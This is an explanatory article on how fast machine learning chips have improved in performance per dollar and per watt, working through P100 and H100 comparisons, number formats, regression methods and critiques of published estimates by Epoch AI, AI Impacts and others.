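# How fast machine learning chips have improved per dollar and per watt

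## What is measured and how a yearly rate is calculated

Machine learning chips are processors that do the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Two ratios describe their efficiency. Performance per dollar, or price-performance, is the number of operations a chip can carry out each second divided by its price, and it determines how much computation a budget buys. Performance per watt, or energy efficiency, is the same number of operations divided by the chip's rated power, and it determines how much computation a data center can do with the electricity it can get. Both ratios have grown quickly for more than a decade, although published estimates of the average yearly gain range from about 26% to more than 130%.

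The most common kind of machine learning chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, which means repeating the same simple calculation across millions of pixels. Neural networks also repeat simple calculations, because nearly all their work is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and a GPU can handle many entries at once. The American company NVIDIA dominates the market, with about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and more than 66% of the computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Google designs its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon designs Trainium chips.

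Measuring a trend starts with choosing which chips to count. Some researchers count general GPUs, meaning graphics processors of every kind, including gaming cards. Others count only ML chips. Epoch AI's public dataset of more than 180 ML chips includes a chip if someone trained a notable AI model on it, or if its description, number formats or product family show that the maker built it for machine learning. A narrower choice is to count only the leading chips, meaning the best available at a given time, though studies define "best" differently. Researchers can also weight each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so that chips with few sales have little effect on the average.

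### Peak speed

Chip speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. Chips do so many that makers give speeds in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s).

The speed on a datasheet is a peak calculated by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each completes per clock cycle and the number of cycles per second. NVIDIA's P100, from 2016, has 3,584 general arithmetic units. Each can multiply two numbers and add a third in one cycle, which counts as two operations, and the faster version of the chip reaches 1.48 billion cycles per second, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Rounds Out Pascal Tesla Accelerator Lineup*. The product is 10.6 TFLOP/s, the same figure NVIDIA (2016) lists.

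Real programs run below a chip's peak speed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, point out that NVIDIA bases its peaks on the "boost" clock, a speed the chip can hold only for a limited time before it runs too hot. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts the share of the peak that training runs reach at between 20% and 70%. Researchers use the peak anyway, because makers publish it for nearly every chip and no single benchmark covers the whole period. This distorts the growth rate only if the share of the peak that programs reach changes over the years.

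A chip has several peak speeds, one for each number format it supports. The format sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. FP32 uses 32, FP16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Variants include BF16 (16 bits, divided differently between range and precision), TF32 (19 bits) and INT8 (8-bit whole numbers). Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but they need smaller circuits and less data movement, so halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. The P100 does 21.2 TFLOP/s in FP16, exactly twice its FP32 figure. When it came out, NVIDIA described 32-bit numbers as the usual choice for training. Developers have since learned to train and run models with far fewer bits.

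A second source of speed is the tensor core, a unit built only for matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017 with the V100. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, each first-generation tensor core could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in a single cycle, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps. NVIDIA (2019) lists the SXM2 version of the V100 at 125 TFLOP/s on its tensor cores, compared with 15.7 TFLOP/s in FP32 on its general units.

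Stated peak speeds can also depend on sparsity. Since 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to skip zeros if at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero, which doubles the stated peak. Data without that pattern gain nothing. The doubling is easy to miss in datasheets, since NVIDIA (2024) lists the tensor speeds of its H100 chip with sparsity and mentions only in a footnote that the speeds without it are half as large. The halved figures, called dense speeds, are the ones to use unless there is reason to think the data fit the pattern.

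A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, the units that do the arithmetic and whether sparsity is used. For the H100, the peaks compiled by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood are 67 TFLOP/s for FP32 on general units, 134 for FP16 on the same units, 989 for FP16 on tensor cores, 1,979 for FP8 on tensor cores and 3,958 for FP8 with sparsity. The highest figure is 59 times the lowest, on the same hardware.

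Analysts commonly reduce these peaks to one number in one of two ways. Epoch AI records each chip's highest speed in any format of 8 bits or more, so supporting a narrower format can raise a chip's figure. Total processing performance (TPP), which the US government uses in its export rules for AI chips, multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in the format and takes the highest result. TPP therefore measures the gains from everything except narrower formats. For example, the P100's TPP is 339 in both FP32 (10.6 × 32) and FP16 (21.2 × 16), and the H100's is about 15,830 in both FP16 and FP8 on its tensor cores.

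### Dollars and watts

Price usually means the release price, which is what one chip cost when it first went on sale. Release prices are uncertain because NVIDIA typically announces no official retail price for its top data-center chips, and the large customers who buy most of them negotiate privately. Epoch AI collects its release prices from catalogs and news reports and does not adjust them for bulk discounts. If the percentage discount stayed constant over time, it would not affect the growth rate, but this cannot be checked because the deals are private.

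Some chips have no purchase price. Google, for instance, long offered its TPUs only for rent. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI estimated the cost of such chips from the hourly price on Google's cloud service. It assumed that 40% of that price was profit, so an hour at $2.00 would count as $1.20 of cost. To make purchased chips comparable, it spread their price over two years of use. This gives operations per dollar instead of operations per second per dollar. For purchased chips, the change multiplies every figure by the number of seconds in two years, which raises the whole trend without changing its yearly rate of growth.

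Adjusting for inflation changes the yearly growth rate. Nominal prices are the dollars people paid at the time, and real prices convert them to the dollars of a single year. Suppose performance per dollar grows 40% a year in nominal prices while general prices rise 3% a year. In real terms the growth is 1.40 × 1.03 − 1, or about 44%, because the older chips' prices are higher when converted to today's dollars. Epoch AI's 2023 study adjusts for inflation, while Epoch AI's dataset and the study by Del Sozzo and colleagues use nominal prices.

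Thermal design power (TDP), the heat in watts that a chip's cooling system must be able to remove, stands in for power consumption. All the electricity a chip consumes ends up as heat, so TDP gives a fair idea of consumption under sustained load, though it is not a measurement. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a standard textbook for the rule that TDP is often about two-thirds of peak draw. Average draw is usually lower than TDP, and makers add different safety margins.

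### The P100 against the H100

Two of NVIDIA's flagship data-center chips, the P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022, illustrate the calculation. Each comes as an SXM module, which mounts directly on a server's main board, and as a slower PCIe card for a standard slot. The SXM P100 is rated at 300 watts. NVIDIA lists the SXM H100 at up to 700 watts and 67 TFLOP/s in FP32. The example uses the prices in Epoch AI's 2026 overview, $5,700 for the P100 and $34,000 for the H100.

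In FP32 on general units, the H100 is 67 ÷ 10.6 = 6.3 times as fast as the P100 and costs 6.0 times as much. Speed per dollar therefore rose about 6% in six years. The table gives the same calculation for FP16, where the H100 has tensor cores and the P100 does not, and for the lowest-precision format on each datasheet.

| Comparison | P100, TFLOP/s | H100, TFLOP/s (dense) | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Gain per watt |
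|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, general units | 10.6 | 67 | 6.3× | 1.06× | 2.7× |
| FP16, tensor cores on the H100 | 21.2 | 989 | 47× | 7.8× | 20× |
| Lowest format (FP16, then FP8) | 21.2 | 1,979 | 93× | 16× | 40× |

Few buyers of an H100 plan to use it as the first row describes, since they pay for the tensor cores. The last row counts an 8-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one, which is fair only if the model works as well with the less precise numbers. Comparing a developer who trained in FP32 in 2016 with one who trained in FP16 on tensor cores in 2022 gives the same sixteenfold gain. That comparison may be the closest to what users experienced, but part of the gain comes from the discovery that 16 bits are enough.

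The prices need more care than the speeds. According to TechPowerUp's *Tesla P100 PCIe 16 GB*, an entry in an online hardware database, the $5,699 launch price is for the PCIe card, which is slower than the SXM module in the table. *NVIDIA Tesla P100 Price Analysis*, by the server builder Microway, quoted $7,374 for that card in 2016 and $9,428 for the module. The Next Platform had no list prices from NVIDIA and guessed $5,500 for the card and $10,500 for the module.

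Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hopper H100 80GB Price Revealed* reported in 2022 that a Japanese retailer was asking about $33,000 before tax for the H100. That price is also for the PCIe card, so a strict comparison of PCIe cards is possible. NVIDIA's datasheet for the P100 card (NVIDIA, 2016) lists 9.3 TFLOP/s in FP32 and 18.7 in FP16. For the H100 card, NVIDIA lists 51 TFLOP/s in FP32. Its FP16 and FP8 figures assume sparsity, and halving them to remove that assumption gives 757 and 1,513 TFLOP/s.

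| Versions and prices | FP32 per dollar | FP16 per dollar | Lowest format per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SXM speeds, $5,700 and $34,000 | 1.06× | 7.8× | 16× |
| PCIe cards, $5,699 and $32,955 | 0.95× | 7.0× | 14× |
| SXM modules, $9,428 and $34,000 | 1.8× | 13× | 26× |

The PCIe row is the most reliable because each speed is divided by the price of the same card. Like the first row, it shows almost no gain in speed per dollar in FP32 and a seven- or eightfold gain in FP16. The SXM row looks better for the H100, but it assumes that an SXM module cost $34,000. Prices also vary by seller. Supermicro's *NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen 5.0 x16 Graphics Card*, an undated shop page, lists an original price of $27,295. Using that price and Microway's $7,374, the FP16 gain between the PCIe cards is 11-fold.

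Epoch AI states that the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100. Dividing the H100 module's 8-bit speed per dollar by the P100 card's FP16 speed per dollar, at the prices in the first row, gives roughly the same figure. The comparison therefore uses each chip's lowest-precision format, and reading it as progress within one format would overstate that progress by a factor of two.

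### From many chips to one rate

A gain of 7.8 times over six years corresponds to 41% a year, because 1.41 to the sixth power is about 7.8. But for the same pair of chips, the rate is 1% a year in FP32 and 58% in the lowest-precision format, and even within FP16 it ranges from 38% to 53% depending on which of the three sets of prices above is used. Because two chips are too few to give a reliable rate, the standard method is to fit a line through data on many chips.

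A quantity that grows by a constant percentage traces an ever steeper curve, which is awkward to fit. Its logarithm rises along a straight line. So the analyst takes the natural logarithm of each chip's efficiency E and regresses it on the release date t, in years:

ln E = a + b·t

The regression picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Using logarithms also makes a chip 20% above the line count the same whether it dates from 2010 or 2025. In a fit to the raw numbers, the newest chips would largely determine the line.

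Each year adds the slope b to the logarithm of efficiency, which multiplies efficiency by e^b, so the yearly rate of improvement is e^b − 1. The doubling time T, in years, satisfies e^(bT) = 2, so T = ln 2 / b, or about 0.693 / b. Del Sozzo and colleagues use these formulas.

| Yearly rate | Slope b | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.231 | 3.0 years | 10× |
| 30% | 0.262 | 2.6 years | 14× |
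| 40% | 0.336 | 2.1 years | 29× |
| 49% | 0.399 | 1.7 years | 54× |
| 60% | 0.470 | 1.5 years | 110× |

Modest differences in the first column become large in the last. After a decade, a chip measure that improves 40% a year is about twice as high as one that started at the same level and improved 30% a year.

The table can also show whether a published yearly rate and doubling time agree. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives a doubling time of 2 years, which matches 40% after rounding. Epoch AI's 2026 overview pairs the same 40% with a doubling time of about 2.7 years, but doubling every 2.7 years means 29% a year, so the two figures cannot both be right.

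Some researchers report how fast the energy or money needed per operation falls instead of how fast efficiency rises. A watt is one joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt is the same as operations per joule, the inverse of energy per operation. If energy per operation falls by 31% in a year, each operation needs 0.69 times as much energy as before, so operations per joule rise by a factor of 1 / 0.69 = 1.45, or 45%. The same conversion applies to dollars per operation.

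If speed grows 60% a year and price 15%, performance per dollar grows by 1.60 / 1.15 − 1, or 39% a year. Subtracting the two percentages would wrongly give 45%. The slopes b can be subtracted, as long as both come from the same chips.

### How certain a fitted rate is

Chips scatter around the line, so a different sample of chips would have given a somewhat different slope. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If we drew many new samples in the same way and computed a 90% interval from each, about 90% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

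One way to get the range is to use the regression's standard error for b, which measures how much the slope would typically vary from sample to sample. Suppose b is 0.34 with a standard error of 0.02. The yearly rate is then 40%, and its standard error is about e^0.34 × 0.02, or 2.8 percentage points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way, from roughly 36% to 45%. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate their standard errors this way.

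Epoch AI's 2023 study calculates the interval by bootstrap resampling, which uses repeated random draws instead of the formula. Each round draws 45 chips at random from the original 45, putting each chip back before the next draw, so some chips appear more than once and about a third not at all. The line is then fitted to this new list and its slope recorded. After 1,000 rounds, the slopes are sorted and the lowest 5% and highest 5% discarded. The remaining range is the 90% interval. For the FP32 speed of 45 ML chips, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.3 years, with an interval from 2.1 to 2.6. This is equivalent to growth of 35% a year, give or take about four points.

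When the intervals of two rates do not overlap, the rates differ by more than sampling scatter would explain. Two rates can still differ significantly when their intervals partly overlap.

Both methods account only for the scatter among the chips in the sample. If performance per dollar is calculated by dividing SXM speeds by PCIe prices, or if the dataset records FP32 speeds where users run FP16, every resample contains the same error and the interval does not get wider.

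## The 2022 estimate from 470 graphics cards

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, made the first large estimate of progress per dollar by fitting a line to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They found that FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33% a year. Later work has revised the figure, mostly upward. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* gives 49% a year for 2023 to 2025, with each chip weighted by what buyers spent on it. Within the 2022 dataset, the estimated rate ranged from 26% to 40% a year depending on which cards were counted.

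### Building the dataset

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu merged two existing collections. One came from the Median Group, a small research organization, and covered 223 GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD. The other listed prices and speeds for 413 GPUs and draws on *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019), which gathered specifications for 4,031 processors that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA had released since January 2000. Of these, 1,929 were GPUs and the rest were central processing units (CPUs), a computer's general-purpose processors.

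Sun and colleagues studied whether the old rules of chip scaling still held, and their paper reports no prices. They found that the operations per second a GPU delivers per watt doubled every three to four years, which is growth of 19% to 26% a year. They recorded base clocks instead of boost clocks, so speeds calculated from their data are lower than NVIDIA's own figures. For cards with two GPU chips, such as NVIDIA's Tesla K80, they counted only one. Dividing one chip's speed by the price of the whole card would halve the card's apparent performance per dollar, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu do not mention correcting for this.

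The two collections together held 636 entries. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu removed duplicates, near-identical versions of the same product, and all cards from before 2006. They published their code but could not publish the data, so outsiders cannot check individual prices.

The estimate excludes cards from before 2006 for two reasons. Older cards predate the changes that let GPUs do general calculations as well as graphics, so it is unclear whether their speeds mean the same thing. Their speeds also could not be verified. No published FLOP/s figure could be found for 14 of the 15 pre-2006 entries the paper lists, so the source of those numbers is uncertain.

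A second exclusion seems to rest on a factual mistake, though a fairly harmless one. For 20 GPUs, the recorded FP16 speed was about 60 times lower than the FP32 speed, while every other card was at least as fast in FP16 as in FP32. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected errors and dropped those FP16 values, but some NVIDIA cards are that slow. AnandTech's *FP16 Throughput on GP104*, a 2016 review of the GeForce GTX 1080 gaming card, measured FP16 at one sixty-fourth of the FP32 rate, and NVIDIA confirmed the result. The chip has one FP16-capable unit for every 128 FP32 units, so developers can test FP16 programs on it but not run them fast. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Half-precision throughput on compute 6.1* also said that the low rate listed for this chip generation was "not an error."

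The 20 values were therefore probably genuine. Leaving them out is still defensible, since nobody who cared about speed would run FP16 arithmetic on a card whose FP32 units could do the same work. The exclusion affects only the FP16 trend, because the cards' FP32 speeds stayed in.

The choice of FP32 for the main result matters more. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had both a price and an FP16 speed for only 91 GPUs. On those cards, FP16 performance per dollar doubled every 2.3 years, close to the FP32 figure. Because the difference was not statistically significant, they used the format with the most data. However, the 95% interval for the FP16 doubling time runs from 1.69 to 3.62 years, equivalent to growth of 21% to 51% a year. That range is too wide to show that FP16 and FP32 improved at the same pace, and the two can diverge widely once chips have tensor cores, as the P100 and H100 showed.

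In the FP16 sample, speed doubled every 2.91 years, more slowly than speed per dollar, which implies that the average price of the 91 cards fell by about 6% a year. That would happen if FP16 support spread from expensive cards to cheaper ones. If so, part of the FP16 trend reflects a changing mix of products.

In a check on the main sample, speed grew at almost the same rate across 1,848 GPUs with a known speed, whether or not their price was known. Cards with a known price tended to be faster, which raises the trend line but doesn't change its slope.

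### One dataset, several rates

The table gives the results, with doubling times converted to yearly rates. The last column is the doubling time of speed alone.

| Group | Cards | Performance per dollar doubles every (95% interval) | Yearly rate (95% interval) | Speed doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 years (2.24–2.72) | 33% (29–36%) | 2.31 years |
| GPUs used in ML research, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 years (1.54–3.13) | 40% (25–57%) | 2.00 years |
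| Top GPUs, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 years (2.54–3.52) | 26% (22–31%) | 2.69 years |
| GPUs with FP16 data, FP16 | 91 | 2.30 years (1.69–3.62) | 35% (21–51%) | 2.91 years |

The three FP32 rates differ because each covers a different group of GPUs. The line through all 470 GPUs describes the typical product and counts an obscure budget card as much as a bestseller. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to broad samples of this kind because such samples give weight to chips that few people use and leave out tensor operations. For the top group, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu took the card with the highest performance per dollar in each month, so a cheap gaming card can qualify and a fast but expensive data-center card may not.

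The ML group depends on which GPUs laboratories chose to buy. In an earlier review of 75 papers presenting milestone ML models, the same researchers found 42 GPU models in use, 26 of which were in the merged dataset. The group's line can therefore rise because GPUs improved or because laboratories moved to better ones among those on sale.

### Did laboratories just buy better cards?

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that the second reason explained part of the faster ML rate. Laboratories may have spent more on top GPUs over time, so the 40% may overstate how fast the hardware itself improved. They noted that the older ML cards rank in the middle for performance per dollar, while the newest rank near the top. They therefore preferred 2.5 years as the underlying doubling time and considered anything under two years implausible.

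It is not clear that the two rates really differ. The slope b is 0.335 for the ML group and 0.282 for all GPUs, a gap of 0.053. If the two samples are treated as independent, the published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.060 for that gap. Because the gap is smaller than its standard error, it could easily be due to chance, as the authors acknowledged.

If laboratories were moving up the range to more expensive cards, the price of an ML card should have risen faster than the price of GPUs in general. Subtracting the study's slope for speed per dollar from its slope for speed gives a rough estimate of price growth, which is about 1% a year for the ML cards and about 2% for all 470 GPUs. With only 26 ML cards, that difference means little, but there is no sign that laboratories moved to more expensive cards. If their choices did raise the trend, they did so by finding cards that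 offered more speed for the money.

Epoch AI's 2023 study provides a second check with a larger ML sample. In it, FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years for both ML chips and general GPUs, so speed was no longer improving faster in the ML group. A steady move toward more powerful chips should have kept the ML group ahead. Performance per dollar still doubled faster for ML chips, in 2.1 years against 2.5, but the 90% interval for the ML figure ran from 1.6 to 2.9 years and so included the general rate. It is still reasonable to suspect that changes in which cards were bought affected the trend, since the choice of cards clearly wasn't random, but neither study's data show that they mattered much.

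### Is the best card improving more slowly?

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu were firmer about the top group, calling its doubling time significantly longer than that of GPUs in general. The top group's interval, 2.54 to 3.52 years, slightly overlaps the general one, 2.24 to 2.72 years, but this does not by itself refute the claim. The slopes are 0.235 for the top group and 0.282 for GPUs in general, with standard errors of about 0.019 and 0.014. For independent samples, the standard error of the 0.047 gap is √(0.019² + 0.014²), or 0.024. The gap is then 1.96 standard errors, which is the conventional threshold for significance.

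The samples are not independent, however, because all 57 top cards are among the 470. An unusually good card pulls both lines in the same direction, so part of the error cancels when one slope is subtracted from the other. If the top cards are spread over the years like the rest, the overlap reduces the standard error to about 0.022 and the gap becomes 2.1 standard errors, which slightly strengthens the paper's case.

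A more serious problem is how the top cards were selected. Each had the best score of its month, and that score depends partly on how many cards were competing. Ordinary formulas for the error of a slope ignore this. A better test would draw new samples from all 470 cards, pick the monthly winners in each sample, and compare the two slopes. Several subgroups were also compared with the full sample, which makes one borderline result less surprising. The slower rate is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than "significantly" suggests.

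If the trend is real, the best cards' lead over the average halved between 2006 and 2021. It must stop eventually, because the average card cannot overtake the best one.

### The estimates it meant to replace

Earlier estimates of progress per dollar ranged from about 15% to almost 60% a year. The oldest cover computers in general, mostly CPUs. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a review by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, summarizes them. The economist William Nordhaus found in 2001 that performance per dollar had improved by an average of 55% a year since 1940. The rate varied widely, from under 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s to about 80% after 1980, so estimates could differ greatly depending on the decade in which they start.

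The growth rate also depends on the unit of performance. Using one dataset of CPU prices, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found in 2008 that millions of instructions per second (MIPS) per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years (51% a year), while FLOP/s per dollar took 7.7 years (35% a year). *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014) also used MIPS per dollar, adjusted for inflation, and found a long-run rate close to Nordhaus's. That agreement is limited support for the rate, because AI Impacts traced much of the data in both studies to one collection by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

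Estimates for GPUs disagreed even more. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) concluded that the best FP32 performance per dollar was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15% to 26% a year. It noted that benchmarks with the same name gave different results at different times. It also warned that the remaining errors probably favored results that seemed believable, because the data had been checked for errors mainly when a result looked unbelievable.

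A year later, the Median Group estimated a doubling time of just 1.5 years, or 59% a year. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found problems in that estimate, which the group then corrected. The fitting method may also have affected the result. *how rapidly are gpus improving in price performance*, a 2018 discussion on the forum LessWrong, appears to concern the same estimate. In it, one of the analysts said they had weighted the points unequally because the data did not follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Another participant noticed especially fast gains from 2007 to 2012 and attributed them to GPUs changing from pure graphics hardware into general computing hardware. If that is right, the 2022 trend, which starts in 2006, also includes one-time gains from that change.

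The most detailed predecessor was AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), whose primary author was Asya Bergal. Bergal distinguished release prices from active prices, the prices shops and resellers later charged, and considered active prices closer to what people paid. The main dataset contained 38,138 inflation-adjusted active prices for 352 GPUs. For each 10-day period (30 days for FP16), Bergal discarded the lowest 5% of prices per FLOPS as likely flukes, took the lowest remaining one and fitted a line through these minimums.

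| Bergal's measure | Tenfold gain, active prices | Yearly rate | Tenfold gain, release prices | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 17 years | 15% | 12.5 years | 20% |
| FP16 | 10 years | 26% | 8 years | 33% |
| FP16, counting tensor cores | 4.5 years | 67% | 4 years | 78% |

Bergal rounded the last active-price figure to 5 years in the overall estimate, which corresponds to 58% a year. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite somewhat different numbers for the same study, 14.7 years for FP32 and 6.1 years for the tensor-core measure.

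They dismissed the fast tensor-core result because, they said, tracking only the best offers had left Bergal with nine data points. The criticism is partly right, since few cards ever set a new record for value, and even a long series of minimums can depend on a handful of products. Neighboring minimums often come from the same card, so Bergal's 95% interval for FP32, 16.3 to 18.1 years for a tenfold gain, is probably too narrow. But AI Impacts doesn't report a total of nine data points, and its main results draw on thousands of active prices. The series based on release prices were sparse, but Bergal used them only as supporting evidence.

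The two studies also conflict less than it seems from their main figures. The 2022 study's 33% covers all GPUs at release prices, while Bergal's 15% covers the best offers at active prices. For the best cards at release prices, the 2022 study's figure is 26% and Bergal's is 20%. The studies don't contradict each other on tensor cores, because Bergal measured how quickly prices fell as these new arithmetic units reached the market, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu did not analyze them separately.

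## The 2023 comparison of machine learning chips with GPUs in general

The 2022 study had only 26 cards in its ML group, too few to show whether ML chips improve faster than other GPUs. Epoch AI published a more direct test in November 2023. Hobbhahn, this time with Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos, compared 47 ML chips released from 2010 to 2023 with 1,948 general GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years in both groups. One group improved slightly faster per dollar and the other slightly faster per watt.

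The 47 ML chips are GPUs and TPUs commonly used in notable ML experiments. The general GPUs come from an extended version of the collection by Sun and colleagues, which was also a source for the 2022 study, so the general rate is not an independent measurement. Performance per dollar for general GPUs doubled every 2.5 years, almost the same as the 2.46 years found in 2022.

### Similar growth at different levels

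| Measure | ML chips with data | ML doubling time (90% interval) | ML yearly rate | General doubling time | General yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 speed | 45 | 2.3 years (2.1–2.6) | 35% | 2.3 years | 35% |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 33 | 2.1 years (1.6–2.91) | 39% | 2.5 years | 32% |
| FP32 speed per watt | 43 | 3.0 years (2.7–3.3) | 26% | 2.7 years | 29% |
| Memory capacity | 47 | 4 years (3–6) | 19% | 3.0 years | 26% |
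| Memory bandwidth | 47 | 4 years (3–5) | 19% | 3.6 years | 21% |

ML chips seem to have improved more per dollar than general GPUs, but the ML estimate is based on only 33 chips. The slopes b are 0.330 for ML chips and 0.277 for general GPUs, and the published interval implies a standard error of about 0.06 for the ML slope. The gap of 0.053 is smaller than that standard error, even ignoring any error in the general GPU slope. With the same scatter, it would take about 110 ML chips with known prices to distinguish a gap this small from chance. The 2022 study found an almost identical gap, but its ML group probably shared many cards with this one, so the agreement adds little evidence.

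The difference per watt is closer to being significant, with ML chips improving more slowly than general GPUs. The 2.7-year doubling time for general GPUs lies at the edge of the interval for ML chips. Dividing growth in speed by growth in efficiency suggests that the rated power (TDP) of ML chips rose about 7% a year, against about 5% for general GPUs. Epoch AI saw no clear trend when it plotted TDP directly, though it noted that the latest ML chips might be drawing more power. An increase of 7% a year would multiply power by 2.5 over 13 years, so some of the extra speed probably came from using more electricity.

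Another study of general GPUs found a similar or slightly lower rate. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Baily and colleagues used TechPowerUp's database of NVIDIA and AMD cards and found that the price of a TFLOP/s fell by about 24% a year. That would mean performance per dollar rose about 32% a year. But Baily and colleagues also report that speed rose 23% a year and prices fell 1%, which would mean a rise of only 24%. The true figure is probably between the two. Sun and colleagues also took some of their data from TechPowerUp, so this check is only partly independent.

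The two groups differ more clearly in level than in growth rate. In the regression ln E = a + b·t, they have similar values of b but different values of a. ML chips are faster than the median GPU of their time and deliver more FP32 operations per watt. Epoch AI suggests that researchers pick the most powerful hardware available, and that NVIDIA and Google have built high-end chips specifically for this market. Data-center operators also have good reason to care about electricity use.

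ML chips offer less performance per dollar than other GPUs, at least in FP32. Their buyers also pay for features that this measure doesn't capture, such as tensor cores. NVIDIA fits its top data-center GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, which it leaves out of gaming cards to save money. The H100's direct link to other chips carries 900 gigabytes a second, seven times as much as a standard PCIe 5.0 slot. Large training runs spread a model over thousands of chips, so a cheap card that exchanges data slowly is a poor choice for them.

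Memory improved more slowly than arithmetic in both groups. At the table's rates for ML chips, a 2023 chip could do about five times as many operations per byte fetched from memory as a 2010 chip. Programs that cannot reuse their data enough to match this increase will run further below peak speed, so the table's rates overstate progress for them.

### Putting a price on rented chips

TPUs had no purchase price, so Epoch AI took Google's hourly rental prices on July 3, 2023, subtracted the assumed 40% profit, and compared the results with other chips' release prices spread over two years, or 17,520 hours. A chip that rents for $2.00 an hour, or $1.20 without the profit, is therefore treated as having a purchase price of about $21,000.

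The 40% margin is a guess based only on the 37% discount Google offered to customers who committed to renting for a year. Epoch AI calls it a reasonable lower bound on the profit, presumably because Google would not agree to rent at a loss. If the real margin were 60%, the same chip would cost $0.80 an hour and its performance per dollar would be 1.5 times as high. Because TPUs appear only in the later part of the period, higher values for them would also make the trend line steeper.

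Using rental prices for TPUs also distorts the comparison in two ways. A rental price has to cover the server, the building and the electricity as well as the chip, while a GPU's release price covers only the GPU or card, so TPUs look expensive by comparison. But the 2023 rental price of a TPU from 2017 is probably lower than the price at launch, which makes old TPUs look cheap and would flatten the trend. There is too little public data to say which effect is larger.

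Little of this affects the 39% rate, because probably very few TPUs, and perhaps only one, entered the FP32 trend. The TPU v2 is the only TPU with an FP32 figure in Epoch AI's later table of chip speeds, and only two of the 47 chips in the 2023 study lacked an FP32 figure. The pricing method matters more for the 16-bit and 8-bit figures, which include the other TPUs. FP32 speed is also a misleading measure of the TPU v2, which does 3 TFLOP/s in FP32 but 45 TFLOP/s in 16-bit matrix multiplication.

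### What the FP32 trend leaves out

The choice of number format can reverse the ranking of two chips. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX gaming card had the best FP32 performance per dollar of the ML chips in the 2023 study. But Epoch AI found that NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090, also a gaming card, was about ten times better in INT4 (4-bit whole numbers) because of its tensor cores.

That factor of ten probably comes from comparing INT4 on the NVIDIA card with FP32 on the AMD card, since Epoch AI's later table has no 8-bit speed for the Radeon. Epoch AI also describes INT4 as common in ML training, which conflicts with its remark that even INT8 was not widely used for that purpose. Comparing the two cards at FP16 is fairer. The table below uses Epoch AI's speeds and launch prices of $999 for the Radeon and $1,599 for the RTX 4090. It also compares the efficiency of two NVIDIA data-center chips, the 300-watt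 L40 and the 700-watt H100.

| Chip and measure | FP32 | FP16, fastest units |
|---|---|---|
| Radeon RX 7900 XTX, GFLOP/s per dollar | 61 | 120 |
| GeForce RTX 4090, GFLOP/s per dollar | 52 | 206 |
| L40, GFLOP/s per watt | 302 | 600 |
| H100, GFLOP/s per watt | 96 | 1,410 |

The Radeon is slightly ahead in FP32 but clearly behind in FP16, though by much less than a factor of ten. The reversal is larger for the data-center chips. The L40 has the best FP32 efficiency in the study, three times the H100's, but less than half the H100's efficiency in the 16-bit arithmetic that dominates training.

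To measure the effect of the format more generally, Epoch AI divided each chip's speed in a smaller format by the same chip's FP32 speed. It left out chips that were no faster in the smaller format, because they had no dedicated hardware for it. The averages therefore describe only ML chips that support the format.

| Format, on tensor cores | ML chips with data | Average speedup over FP32 | Speedup on the H100 |
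|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 7 | 5× | 7× |
| FP16 | 8 | 8× | 15× |
| INT8 | 10 | 13× | 30× |

The average for INT4 was 18. These samples are tiny, and Epoch AI calls the FP16 result "very speculative" and gives it as roughly 10 instead of 8 in its summary. Even so, a factor of 8 is three doublings, which would take about seven years at the FP32 rate.

Number formats with fewer bits account for only part of the speedup. On the H100's general units, FP16 is twice as fast as FP32, and moving the same FP16 work to the tensor cores makes it another 7.4 times as fast. The speedup is also large for TF32, which keeps the range of FP32 but drops 13 bits of precision during multiplication. TF32 is on average 5 times as fast as FP32, and developers can use it with programs written for FP32.

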